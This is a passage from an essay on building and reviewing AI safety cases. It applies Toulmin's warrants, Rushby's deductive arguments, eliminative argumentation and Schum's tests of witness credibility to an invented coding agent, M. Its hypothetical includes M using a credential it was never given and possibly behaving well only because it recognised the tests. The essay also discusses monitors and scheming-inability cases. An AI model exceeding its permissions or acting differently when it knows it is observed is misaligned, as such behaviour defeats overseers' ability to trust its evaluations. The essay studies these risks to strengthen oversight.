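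The layout also shows that E5 matters in a second way. M's use of the credential is evidence against the claim, but it is also evidence against the warrant, because M behaved well in tests and then badly in use. How much it counts against the warrant depends on how many tasks M had done by then. If M had done 200, its record in use would be far worse than the tests suggested, and the board should stop relying on them. If it had done 500,000, a single lapse would be no surprise even if the warrant were sound. None of the five items includes this number, although the developer could presumably look it up.

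### What could back the warrant

The most direct backing would be a track record showing that the developer's earlier models usually behaved in use as they had in tests. This would resemble the statistics behind Toulmin's warrant about Saudis. It would require honest records of incidents in use, which usually only the developer has. The track record might also stop being relevant as models improve, because a rule that held for models that couldn't tell a test from real work may fail for one that can.

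The developer could also argue that the tests closely resemble M's real work. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outline such an argument in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which is for a developer who wants to argue that a model cannot make cyberattacks much easier. In a step they call substitution, they move from a claim about a set of hacking exercises to a claim about real hacking. They support this step with the further claim that the exercises and test conditions are representative. As evidence for that claim, they suggest expert opinion, experiments that measure how people of different skill levels do on the same exercises, and studies of how well anyone can forecast a model's results in untested conditions.

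Forecasting studies would suit M best. Someone could use the 3,000 runs to predict how M will behave in an unfamiliar part of the company's systems, and then check the prediction. The other methods apply less well to M, because the template concerns what a model can do and the case for M concerns what it will choose to do. If a model cannot find a security flaw in an exercise despite the evaluators' best efforts, it probably cannot find a similar flaw elsewhere, but an agent that leaves a credential alone in a test is still able to take one at work. Goemans and colleagues also warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose exercises that the model will fail. M's developer would instead be tempted to choose tests that M will pass.

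A third kind of backing would be an explanation of why M stays within its permissions. The developer might show that training led M to request approval before using any new credential, and that this habit does not depend on the details of the tests. A good explanation would also help reviewers identify which changes in M's surroundings could affect whether it stays within its permissions. E3, M's written reasoning, is the only evidence close to such an explanation, and it may omit some of the reasons for M's behavior.

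All three kinds of backing would be incomplete, but a reviewer can't reject the warrant for that reason alone. As Toulmin pointed out, refusing every warrant for inferring the future from the past makes rational prediction impossible. The board has almost no backing at present, and it has to decide how much is enough for this decision.

### Warrants in the two notations

Both common notations for safety cases draw partly on Toulmin's work. Rushby (2015), a computer scientist at SRI International, compares the parts of Toulmin's model of argument with those of an assurance case in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*. The table below builds on this comparison.

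| Toulmin | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claim | Goal |
| Data | Evidence or a subclaim | Solution (evidence) or a subgoal |
| Warrant | Argument | No exact equivalent |
| Backing | A further claim or evidence attached to the argument | Justification |
| Qualifier | None | None |
| Rebuttal | Defeater, or an assumption that the rebuttal is false | Assumption that the rebuttal is false |

Neither notation has a regular place for the qualifier. Rushby thinks that if any step in a safety case is less than certain, every step should have a qualifier to show whether the claims below prove the claim above or only suggest it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their template, which treats every claim as either true or false even though a developer would be more confident in some claims than in others.

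The gap in GSN is less obvious, because a GSN strategy looks like a warrant. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, points out that a strategy only describes how the author divides up a claim, and that authors often leave it out. The strategy in the GSN diagram for M was to argue from tests, outside review and M's reasoning. This outlines the argument but gives no reason to believe that good behaviour in tests will continue in use.

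### The missing argument in the cyber template

CAE has a place for the warrant, but an author can leave it empty. Feakins and colleagues correctly criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for supporting a claim with evidence and no argument. The template divides the risk of cyberattack into conventional attacks, which experts understand from past cases, and novel ones. The branch on conventional attacks contains a series of argument nodes, but the claim that the system poses no risk of novel attack rests directly on three items of evidence: the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, it has a procedure for revising the safety case if it finds one, and it can take the system offline in an emergency.

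The accompanying text does give some reasoning. Nobody can test a model for attacks nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues propose to watch for them after release. They also give two reasons for doubt: harm might come faster than the developer can respond, and the developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

Writing out the warrant shows that adding the missing box would not be enough to fix the argument. The warrant would have to be something like "if a developer monitors for novel attacks and can respond to them, its system poses no risk of novel attack." That is false, because the developer can't detect an attack until someone has at least begun one. The three items could support the weaker claim that the developer would probably contain a novel attack before it did unacceptable harm. An argument node would have made it hard to miss that the claim needs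 rewording.

Feakins and colleagues go too far if they mean that every claim needs an argument node between it and its evidence. Several narrow claims elsewhere in the template also rest directly on evidence, and Goemans and colleagues say that an author should keep dividing claims until evidence can support them directly. For a claim such as "the model scored below this threshold", a table of scores is enough. By that standard, the claim about novel attacks was still far too broad to rest on evidence alone.

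### Reconstructing the arguments in a system card

Most AI developers still publish system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, instead of full safety cases. The workshop paper *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) uses diagrams derived from Toulmin's model to examine OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5. Two researchers collected the card's claims and worked out which requirement each one seemed to address, and a third expert helped them settle the final list. They found 74 claims and traced them to 22 requirements that were implicit in the card.

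The support was uneven. Twenty-nine of the claims concerned one requirement, that GPT-5 should have little or no ability to help with chemical or biological weapons. The requirement that GPT-5 should be fair rested on one claim, a set of scores on a test of social bias called BBQ, and the card did not define fairness. In Khuu and colleagues' diagram of the argument about chemical and biological risks, several lines of evidence concerned biology, but the case on chemistry consisted of one assessment against a threshold and the claim that the safeguards work. Half of all the evidence in the diagram concerned those safeguards, so their failure would seriously weaken the argument. A reader could easily miss this in a 60-page report that covers both risks in one section.

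The diagrams contain only conclusions, strategies and evidence, though, so they leave out much of Toulmin's model. In the fairness diagram, the strategy between the BBQ scores and the conclusion "GPT-5 is fair" is "Benchmarking model biases". This is the name of a method, and it has the same fault as a GSN strategy. A warrant would be a rule, such as that a model with good BBQ scores will treat different groups fairly. Once someone writes that rule down, a reader can ask whether it holds in other cultures, a doubt that Khuu and colleagues raise about the test.

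Analysts also risk reading an argument into a text whose authors never set one out. *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant* makes the general objection that it is a mistake to look in a text for a statement that expresses the warrant. The GPT-5 study has a related problem with its 22 requirements, one of which is that GPT-5 should maximise its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope, although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a possible danger. The objection is much weaker when developers write their own safety cases, because they can state which rule they are relying on.

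### Does writing down the warrant only move the doubt?

Wigmore deliberately left warrants off his charts, for two reasons according to Goodwin. Suppose a lawyer argues that a witness is biased because he is related to one of the parties. The lawyer has not said that relatives make biased witnesses, so a chart that included this rule would misrepresent the argument. Wigmore also thought including the rule would be useless, because the court would have to decide whether relatives really are biased, and that would take another inference as open to doubt as the original.

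Goodwin illustrates the point with an example adapted from the Roman teacher Quintilian. A man has blood on his cloak, and someone concludes that he was involved in a fatal stabbing. The warrant would be that people with bloody cloaks have probably been involved in stabbings. Goodwin has little experience of such matters but, as far as she can tell, the rule is false. She finds it more useful to list other ways the blood could have got there. Perhaps the man sacrificed a chicken, but his neighbour testifies that he is an atheist who never sacrifices. Perhaps he had a nosebleed, but a doctor has examined his nose and found nothing wrong. The argument becomes stronger when these explanations fail and weaker when they survive, so it can be assessed without a general rule.

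The example makes warrants look somewhat less useful than they are, because its rule is badly worded. Most bloodstains have nothing to do with murder, but they are surely more common on people who have just taken part in a stabbing than on people who haven't. A warrant worded that way would be true, and it would show that the cloak is only modest evidence. Goodwin is right that the court still couldn't learn from it whether this particular man had a nosebleed. She also thinks Wigmore overstated his case, since advocates do sometimes state and defend generalisations of this kind.

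Her method works well for the cloak because everyone knows how clothes get bloody, so a person who lists the usual causes can be fairly confident of having covered the main ones. Nobody has that sort of experience with agents like M, so a list of other explanations for its clean test runs is more likely to miss something important. Wigmore made an exception for generalisations that rest on more than common experience, such as an expert's testimony that nobody could have seen clearly from where a witness stood. He put these on the chart and gave them their own symbol. Whether a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use is a question for research, so by his rule the warrant for E1 belongs on the chart.

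Wigmore was right that writing down a warrant settles nothing by itself. If the developer writes only "behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use", the board knows no more about M than before. Stating the warrant still helps, because it moves the doubt to a general rule that other people can investigate. The same warrant appears in the case for every model that a developer tests this way, so evidence about how well it held for one model has some bearing on the next. Several companies could collect that evidence together.

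### Should every step above the evidence be deductive?

Rushby agrees with Toulmin that evidence cannot prove that a system is safe, but he wants to confine the uncertainty to the bottom of the argument, where reviewers judge whether the evidence for each of the lowest claims is strong enough, using probabilities if they can. If it is, they treat the claim as a premise. Every step above that should be deductive, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim they support must be true.

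Rushby mainly argues that when subclaims only "strongly suggest" a claim, some further assumption would make the step deductive. If nobody can imagine such an assumption, he considers the step a bad argument. Authors who know the assumption should state it, and those who don't can't tell how large the gap in their reasoning is. He adds that reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time, and that authors who allow weaker steps tend to add extra claims for reassurance without knowing when they have enough.

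Rushby gives the example of an engineer who argues that a system is probably safe because the team has dealt with every hazard it found. In his version, the engineer argues that the system is safe if the team has dealt with all its hazards, that these are all the hazards, and that the team has dealt with each of them. The conclusion follows with certainty from these premises. The doubt is all in the premise that the list is complete, which the engineer has to support with evidence about how the team searched.

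Rushby considers Toulmin's continuing influence on safety cases unfortunate. He thinks Toulmin's scheme suits subjects such as ethics, where people may disagree even about the premises, but that doubts about an engineered system are doubts about facts.

Those who side with Toulmin usually reply that real arguments are defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion even if all the premises remain true. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) therefore allows warrants that contain a word such as "generally" and list exceptions. Rushby names several software researchers who hold that safety cases are too complex and uncertain to be deductive. He also discusses a problem raised by the philosopher Carl Hempel. A metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, but only if no rigid material encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on without limit. If even a law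 of physics has exceptions that nobody can list in full, a rule about software will have them too. Rushby answers that whoever writes a safety case should state the assumptions it relies on and give evidence that these are sufficient, so reviewers know exactly what to challenge.

Rewritten in Rushby's way, the argument from E1 would be:

1. M stayed within its permissions in the tests.
2. M behaves in use as it did in the tests.
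3. Therefore, M stays within its permissions in use.

The warrant is now premise 2, and the step to the conclusion is beyond dispute. But premise 2 is false, because M used the credential in E5 and did nothing similar in the tests. The developer has to replace it with a more exact premise, such as that M exceeds its permissions in fewer than one task in 1,000, both in the tests and in use. The developer then has to weaken the conclusion to match. In Toulmin's layout, the developer could have written "presumably" and left the warrant unchanged. Rushby's method forces developers to state more precisely what they are relying on.

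It does not make premise 2 easier to support. The developer would still need a track record, representative tests or an explanation of M's behaviour, and the premise could still fail in ways that nobody has listed. Rushby's answer to Hempel works best where engineers can list the possibilities and have long experience of the method. He notes that no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the most demanding level of the industry's guidelines. He concedes that opaque, machine-learned software in unpredictable surroundings is hard for his approach to handle, and suggests gathering some of the evidence while the system is running. Goemans and colleagues describe uncertainty over whether an analysis is complete as perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases.

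The two views differ less in practice than in theory. Rushby recommends that authors accept steps that are less than certain while they develop a case, and insist on deductive ones only when they finish it. Safety cases for agents like M are still at the development stage. The developer should write out premise 2, as Rushby would want, because otherwise nobody will look for evidence of it. Until that evidence is much better, the developer should also add a qualifier such as "probably" and list the known circumstances in which the premise would fail, as Toulmin would ask.

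## Rebuttals, defeaters and the elimination of doubt

Toulmin used the word "rebuttal" for every circumstance in which a warrant fails, but his examples about Harry, the man born in Bermuda, defeat the argument in different ways. If Harry has become an American, the claim that he is a British subject is false. If his parents were foreigners, his birthplace no longer shows that he is a British subject, but he may have become one in some other way.

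The philosopher John Pollock later gave these two kinds of objection separate names. He used the word "defeater" for any information that would oblige someone to withdraw a conclusion. A rebutting defeater attacks the conclusion itself, and an undercutting defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the conclusion. Henry Prakken, who studies formal models of argument, drew attention to undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence. In Harry's case, the information that he was really born in London would be an undermining defeater. Goodenough and colleagues applied all three kinds to assurance cases.

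Each type corresponds roughly to one of the three responses that Wigmore thought an opposing lawyer could make to a fact:

| Defeater | What it attacks | The lawyer's response | Example for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Offer a rival fact | M used a credential that nobody had given it (E5) |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Accept the fact and explain it away | M behaved well in the 3,000 runs because it recognised them as tests |
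| Undermining | The evidence | Deny the fact | The scoring program missed unauthorised actions, so some of the 3,000 runs were not clean |

A defence lawyer usually has to choose between these responses. A jury that hears both "he was not there" and "he was there, but it was self-defence" will probably believe neither. A reviewer of M can raise all three objections at once, because the reviewer only has to show where the developer's account could fail, not give a rival account of what happened.

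The developer needs a different reply to each type. It can answer the undermining defeater by checking the scores. The undercutting defeater applies even if the runs were clean, so the developer would need another kind of evidence to answer it, such as tests that M cannot distinguish from real work. To answer E5, the developer has to change M, narrow the claim or show that the incident was not what it seemed.

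Whether E5 rebuts the top claim depends on the definition of a rebutting defeater. Goodenough and colleagues define it as a condition under which the claim is always false. By that definition, E5 rebuts "M always stays within its permissions" but not the top claim, which covers only serious future actions. Pollock's definition requires only a reason to think the conclusion false, so by his definition E5 rebuts the top claim too. E5 is also an undercutting defeater, because it counts against the warrant behind E1.

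Reviewers run into such overlaps in practice. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński (2015), in *Integrating Confidence and Assurance Arguments*, examined a safety case for an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to a patient. They used a list of five types of defeater, three of them kinds of undercutting. They often could not decide which type a doubt belonged to, and their reviewer soon found it more efficient to read the case freely than to work from the list. The types seem more useful for deciding how to answer a doubt than for finding one.

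### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein built a method on defeaters that they later called eliminative argumentation. The author lists reasons for doubting a claim instead of gathering support for it, looks for evidence that eliminates each doubt, and reports how many have been eliminated. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) accordingly defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

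The 2012 report by Goodenough and colleagues uses the example of a program made of four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains a gross error, meaning one that would show up every time the block ran. Each block has one rebutting defeater, and a single test that runs three of the blocks successfully eliminates three of these. The step from "every block has run successfully" to "no block contains a gross error" is true by definition, which eliminates the only undercutting defeater. Three undermining defeaters remain: someone may have marked the test wrongly, run it on another version of the program, or misreported which blocks ran. The test and the definition together eliminate four of the eight defeaters, which Goodenough and colleagues write as 4/8.

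This number is a count, not a probability in the usual sense. Suppose that one block in 1,000 contains a gross error. The program then has a 99.6% chance of being free of gross errors before anyone tests it, and a 99.9% chance after someone has checked three blocks. The probability hardly changes, while the count rises from zero to three. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the count because it shows this progress. The probability is still useful if the error rate is known, but nobody has a comparable rate for agents like M.

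The idea of eliminating doubt goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists should establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. In the 1970s the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen developed it into a system of "Baconian" probability, partly to explain proof in court. A prosecutor has to rule out the innocent explanations of the evidence, and a statistic can make guilt likely without ruling out any of them.

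Baconian probability runs from no information to the elimination of every doubt on the list. A score of 0/8 means that nobody has yet eliminated any of the eight doubts, and the claim may well be true. Ordinary probability runs from disproof to proof, so a probability of 0 means that the claim is false. Simplifying a Baconian score of 4/8 to 1/2 would be wrong, because 1/2 means that there were only two doubts and one has been eliminated.

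### Seven of nine doubts about M

Suppose that the developer and its reviewers list nine doubts about the top claim, and that the developer then investigates them. (The further findings are invented, like the rest of the example.)

| Doubt | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The scoring program missed unauthorised actions | Undermining | Gone: engineers rechecked all 3,000 runs |
| 2. The runs tested an older version of M | Undermining | Gone: the version records match |
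| 3. M's training included the tests | Undercutting | Gone: a search of the training data found no copies |
| 4. M recognised the tests | Undercutting | Open |
| 5. The tests left out some kinds of work that M does in use | Undercutting | Gone: a comparison with M's task records found no gap |
| 6. The outside reviewers could not use all of M's tools | Undercutting | Gone: access logs show that they could |
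| 7. The reviewers saw lapses and judged them minor | Undercutting | Gone: they confirm that they saw none |
| 8. The file of M's written reasoning has pages missing | Undermining | Gone: it matches the server's copy |
| 9. M will again use credentials that nobody gave it, and do serious harm | Rebutting | Open |

The developer can now report 7/9. This means people thought of nine reasons for doubt and the evidence has eliminated seven. It does not mean that M is 78% likely to be safe. Few people would have expected the version records to be wrong or the file to be incomplete, whereas M has already misused a credential once. If M recognised the tests, most of the other work in the table is much weaker evidence. The board could reasonably refuse to approve M at 7/9 but approve another agent at 5/9 if its remaining doubts were trivial.

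The score also depends on how people divide and list the doubts. The developer could split the doubt about scoring into three: that the program skipped some runs, misread some logs or used too narrow a definition of "unauthorised". If the engineers' recheck resolved all three, the score would rise from 7/9 to 9/11 without any new evidence. If a reviewer instead added a tenth doubt to the original nine, the score would fall to 7/10, although M would be no more dangerous and the board would know more.

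Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If they argue about the routes through their small program instead of its blocks, the same test eliminates one of two rebutting defeaters rather than three of four. They conclude that nobody should compare the scores of different arguments. If 15,000 successful tests are enough to eliminate a doubt, another 15,000 do not change the score, because the point is already settled.

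The list of open doubts is therefore more useful to the board than the score. When the developer cannot eliminate a doubt, Goodenough and colleagues say it can only fix the system or change the claim so that the doubt no longer matters. If a device fails in the cold, for example, its maker can redesign it or tell customers not to use it below freezing. M's developer could largely resolve the doubt that E5 raises by blocking M's access to stored credentials, or by limiting the claim to machines that hold none. The doubt about test recognition is harder to remedy because it concerns the value of the evidence about M's behaviour in general.

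*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether eliminating a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it to the level people had before anyone mentioned the doubt. The answer probably depends on whether they had already allowed for the doubt. If a board had allowed for the possibility that M had trained on the tests, it should become more confident when the search finds no copies. If it had never considered that possibility, it was too confident to begin with, and the search only gives it a better reason for the confidence it had.

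There is little evidence on how the method performs in practice. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used it for a certification in 2018, after years of using GSN and Bayesian networks. The company reported that the method lets people doubt the structure of an argument as well as its evidence, and that it appears to make the case "more honest". This is one company's impression of its own work, but it fits the example of M, where E5 is easy to see in the table.

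### The demand that a case be indefeasible

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) require confidence in a case to be indefeasible, which is a stricter test than a count. The people responsible must be so sure they have dealt with every doubt that they cannot imagine any new information that would change their verdict.

Rushby took this criterion from the philosophy of knowledge. In an example from Bertrand Russell, Alice looks at a clock that shows two o'clock, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, yet she does not seem to *know* the time. If she learned that the clock had stopped, she would lose her reason. Similarly, if M were safe but the scoring program passed every run regardless of what M did, M's board would be right to think M safe, but only by luck.

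Defeaters can also have defeaters of their own. In another standard example, someone sees a man who looks like Tom Grabit steal a library book. Tom's mother says that he is away and that his identical twin was in the library, which would undercut the sighting. But she has dementia, and Tom has no twin. These facts defeat the objection, so the belief that Tom stole the book survives. Philosophers have worried that such a sequence of defeaters could go on for ever. Rushby leaves that problem to them, on the grounds that engineers need well-justified beliefs and not a complete theory of knowledge.

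A team that uses Assurance 2.0 keeps a record of this back and forth. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, explain that anyone with a doubt attaches it to the part of the diagram it concerns. The claim it affects then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top. Unsupported does not mean false: a flaw in the argument that M is safe doesn't show that M is dangerous. The team investigates the doubt, and there are three ways to settle it:

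- The team refutes the doubt. The claims regain their support, and the doubt stays on file as a comment.
- The team confirms the doubt. It then has to change the argument, and perhaps the system too.
- The team accepts the doubt as a residual risk and explains why the risk is small enough to tolerate.

One possible doubt is that M was trained on the tests. The developer refutes it with a search that found no copies. A reviewer objects that the search looked only for exact copies, while M may have trained on reworded versions. This objection defeats the refutation, so the original doubt is open again and the top claim is unsupported until the developer runs a better search. Keeping the exchange on file lets a later reviewer with the same worry see what the developer did about it.

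By this standard, 7/9 is no better than 1/9 as a basis for approval, because even one open doubt leaves the top claim unsupported. The developer would have to settle both remaining doubts. It would struggle to justify accepting test recognition as a residual risk, because it would have to show that the risk was small, and most of its evidence for that comes from the tests in question. (Assurance 2.0 can also express confidence as a probability, but strictly only once a case has passed this examination.)

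People disagree about whether the board should see the doubts that the team has refuted. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar as saying that "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate", meaning that it should present one side's argument, as a lawyer's brief does. Their software can show or hide these doubts. The board should probably see them in M's case, because a refutation may be weaker than the developer thinks, as with the search for exact copies.

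A full record also makes it harder to overstate a case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that people record defeaters inconsistently, which makes it possible to game an audit. It proposes a standard card for each doubt that states who raised it, how they found it, how serious it is, why it was dismissed (if it was), what risk remains and what should prompt another look. A developer could try to improve its score by listing trivial doubts and refuting them all, but a reader would notice if each card had to state how serious the doubt was.

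### Doubts differ in weight

Goodenough and colleagues concede that a score should reflect how likely and how important each doubt is, but they left that problem for later work. *Certus* (2025) describes a language for assessing confidence in assurance cases, and it treats a defeater's credibility as a matter of degree instead of just counting the defeater. Someone still has to judge the degree, and for M's test recognition any figure would be close to a guess.

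Barrett and colleagues propose that a team first investigate doubts about the reasoning, then those that would force the largest changes if correct. The team scores each remaining doubt by adding the probability that it is correct to the confidence that refuting it would bring, then dividing by the effort of investigating it. Their example uses made-up inputs for two doubts about a safety case concerning cyberattacks. The doubt about whether monitoring would catch a new kind of attack in time scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The doubt about whether managers under commercial pressure would shut the system down scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85, so the team should investigate monitoring first.

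These rules would put M's test recognition near the top of the list because it attacks a step in the reasoning. The ranking helps a team decide what to investigate next, but it does not settle which doubts a board may leave open.

Rushby's distinction between two kinds of defeat is more helpful there. In "noetic" defeat, something is wrong or missing that makes the evidence worthless, as when a faulty program has scored the tests. In "graduated" defeat, the evidence is sound but limited, as all testing is, and more of it would help. Rushby requires authors to eliminate every noetic defeater but only to manage the graduated ones, by gathering enough evidence for the claim. For M, the objection that 3,000 runs are too few is graduated, and the developer can meet it with more runs or a weaker claim. Test recognition is closer to noetic, because another 30,000 runs that M recognised as tests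 would be no better than the first 3,000.

How much a doubt matters also depends on what else the case relies on. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reworks Google DeepMind's argument that its model was unable to cause severe harm into a case that relies mainly on safeguards around the model. One doubt in its table is that an AI might use strategies no human would think of, so comparing its abilities with a person's could understate the risk. That doubt and many others would defeat an argument based on inability alone, but they matter less when the case relies mainly on safeguards. Similarly, if a monitor reliably blocked M's unauthorised actions, it would matter less whether M had recognised the tests, but the developer would then have to answer doubts about the monitor.

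### When can the search for doubts stop?

A score of 9/9 would mean only that the developer had dealt with every doubt on its list. Goodenough and colleagues accept that the list is never complete, just as engineers can never be sure they have found every hazard. How many doubts a team finds depends on who is looking. For example, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case looked for counterexamples to its premise that severe harm requires great stealth. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the Knight Capital failure and the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

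If two teams search for doubts separately, the board can roughly estimate how many both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 doubts about M, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's doubts, so it has perhaps found half of all the doubts, which would put the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five that neither noticed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same doubts, which is likely if they have the same training.

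A team can also keep finding doubts indefinitely. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński found 127 in a single review of the infusion pump case, which had about 600 elements, and they recorded only doubts that the reviewer thought credible. The case was an unfinished draft, so the number may be unusually high, but AI now makes doubts very easy to produce. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 doubts that a model generated for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One of them is that nobody has analysed how the car's machine-learning system works inside, so its failures may be unpredictable. This doubt is serious, but a reviewer could raise it about almost any system that uses machine learning, including M.

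Rushby replies that requiring indefeasibility makes it easier to dismiss nuisance doubts. A thorough case will already contain answers to most objections, so a new objection will usually restate an old one or fail for a reason already recorded. This is plausible for aircraft software, where engineers have argued about the same kinds of failure for decades. Reviewers of AI agents, however, can still easily raise a doubt that nobody has answered before.

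Courts face the same problem, and in criminal trials they require the prosecution to remove every reasonable doubt, but not every possible one. American judges often tell juries that a reasonable doubt is based on reason and common sense, and may arise from the evidence or from a lack of evidence. Jarzębowicz and Wardziński applied a similar rule when they recorded only credible doubts.

The rule would require anyone who raises a doubt about M to point to something that happened or to a check that nobody made. E5 meets this requirement easily. The doubt about test recognition also meets it, because nobody has checked whether M can tell a test from real work. The suggestion that every outside reviewer was secretly working for a competitor would fail unless someone had a reason to suspect it. The developer could leave such unsupported doubts off the list and would not have to reply to each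 one, even if a machine generated a hundred of them.

The rule is less reliable for AI than for crime, because it depends on a shared sense of what is far-fetched. Jurors know a good deal about why people lie or steal, but a suggestion about a coding agent that sounds far-fetched to a board may seem ordinary to someone who tests models every week. The people who judge whether a doubt is reasonable should therefore include some who have seen such models fail. The developer should not make that judgement alone, since it would gain from dismissing an awkward doubt as unreasonable.

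A verdict also ends a trial, apart from appeals, whereas M will keep working after the board approves it. The board can stop searching for doubts once new reviewers mostly repeat those already on the list and nobody can give a reason for any new ones. It should also state what would reopen a doubt it has set aside. A second incident should be enough to reopen the doubt about M's use of credentials.

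## Judging the source: developers, evaluators and the model as witnesses

Seven of the nine doubts about M are gone, but the board has not checked any of the seven itself. It has read that engineers rechecked the runs, that the version records match and that the reviewers saw no lapses. Each finding is only as reliable as the person or record it comes from. David Schum, who helped revive Wigmore's charts, condensed much of trial lawyers' long experience of questioning witnesses into a few tests that a board could use.

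### "A witness says X" and "X"

*Thoughts About A Science Of Evidence* (Schum, 2005) starts by distinguishing an event from a report of it. E4 is a report, the developer's statement that it kept the tests out of M's training. The board wants to know whether the tests were in fact kept out. An argument from E4 therefore needs an extra first step, from the statement to the fact, and if that step fails, every later step that depends on it fails too.

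A Massachusetts murder trial shows how much can depend on this step. In 1921 a jury convicted Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti of killing a payroll guard outside a shoe factory. Lewis Pelser, a factory worker, testified that he had heard shots, looked out of a window and seen Sacco. Another worker testified that Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shooting began. Pelser could not have seen Sacco from under a bench, so his position in the room affects whether to believe him, even though it has no bearing on who shot the guard.

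Evidence about other evidence is called ancillary. In *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, Schum (2013) describes how he and Jay Kadane charted 395 items from the trial and from later writing about it, and classed 231 as ancillary. Of the five items about M, only E4 is ancillary. In a disputed case, asking for more evidence about the evidence can be most of the work, though a board used to reading test scores may find the request odd.

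### Three tests of a witness

According to Schum, a witness who reports an event may mislead in three ways, and each calls for its own question:

- **Veracity, or sincerity:** does the witness believe what she says?
- **Objectivity:** did she form that belief from what she observed, or from what she expected or wanted?
- **Observational sensitivity, or accuracy:** how good were her senses, and how good were the conditions?

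Schum derived the tests from the old philosophical definition of knowledge as justified true belief. If a witness knows that something happened, it did happen, she got good evidence of it, and she believed that evidence. The listener has only her words, and has to work backwards from them to her belief, then to her evidence, and then to the event. Schum then searched more than fifty legal treatises for the questions that lawyers use to attack or support a witness. He found 24, and every one bore on at least one of the three tests.

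He separates credibility from competence, which means that the witness had access to the event and could understand it. People often confuse the two, for instance when they believe a source because it was well placed to know, even though such a source can still lie.

A company's statement, such as E4, usually passes through several people. Suppose the vice-president who signs it heard from a manager that the tests were not in the training data, and the manager relied on an engineer who had run a search. Lawyers call second-hand testimony hearsay, and the three tests apply to everyone in the chain. The vice-president may be sincere and still be wrong. The engineer may have built the filter meant to remove the tests, and so expect it to have worked. If he searched only for exact copies, he would have missed reworded ones. He may also lack competence on part of the question if a contractor supplied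 data that he never had access to.

"We kept the tests out" is a denial that someone can check, whereas "We are not aware of any tests in the training data" can be true even if nobody has looked. Schum points out that a witness who says "I don't know" may not know, or may prefer not to tell. The board can avoid much of this difficulty by asking to hear from the engineer and see the record of the search.

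E2 is better in one respect, because the reviewers examined M themselves. But "nothing serious" is partly opinion, so the board has to examine their reasons as well as their honesty. The reviewers may also hope that the developer will hire them again, and even an honest reviewer who would like to find nothing may stop looking a little early.

The board can do most to check accuracy, because accuracy can be measured. Schum borrowed two measures from experiments on hearing and sight. The hit rate is how often a witness reports a signal when there is one, and the false-positive rate is how often she reports one when there is only noise. Suppose that reviewers given three weeks would find a serious fault in 60% of the agents that had one, and would wrongly report one in 5% of those that did not. They would then give a clean report on 95% of sound agents and 40% of faulty ones, so a clean report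 would be about 2.4 times as probable if M were sound as if it were faulty. If the hit rate were 95% and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the ratio would be 19, even though the report would be worded identically.

Nobody has measured these rates for M's reviewers. The developer could do so by giving them several copies of an agent, some with a planted fault and some without, and not telling them which copies had the fault. The copies without a fault are essential because a reviewer who reported a fault every time would have a perfect hit rate. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the measured hit rate would probably be too high, but it would still be more useful than no measurement.

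### Records and the hands they pass through

People can mislabel, alter or misread objects and documents. Schum asks three questions about such tangible evidence: whether it is what someone represents it to be (authenticity), whether the process that produced it would give the same result again (reliability), and whether it shows enough detail without errors (accuracy). Problems with authenticity often don't involve forgery. Schum mentions an excellent-quality intelligence photograph that misled its users because someone had labelled it as two days old when it was about two weeks old.

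Courts establish authenticity by asking for a chain of custody, a record of everyone who held an item between its discovery and the trial. In the Sacco case, a surgeon took four bullets from the guard's body and scratched a Roman numeral on the base of each. He said that bullet III had killed the guard. The prosecution later produced a bullet marked III, with evidence that it had been fired from Sacco's pistol. If someone had switched the bullets in between, the argument would have failed even if the surgeon and the firearms experts were both right. Schum regrets that the court in 1921 showed little concern about custody.

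E1 also reaches the board in stages. M's actions go into a log, a program scores the log, and an engineer copies the scores into a summary for the board. A custody record would list who held the files at each stage and what they changed. It would also include a digital fingerprint of the original log, so that anyone could detect a later edit.

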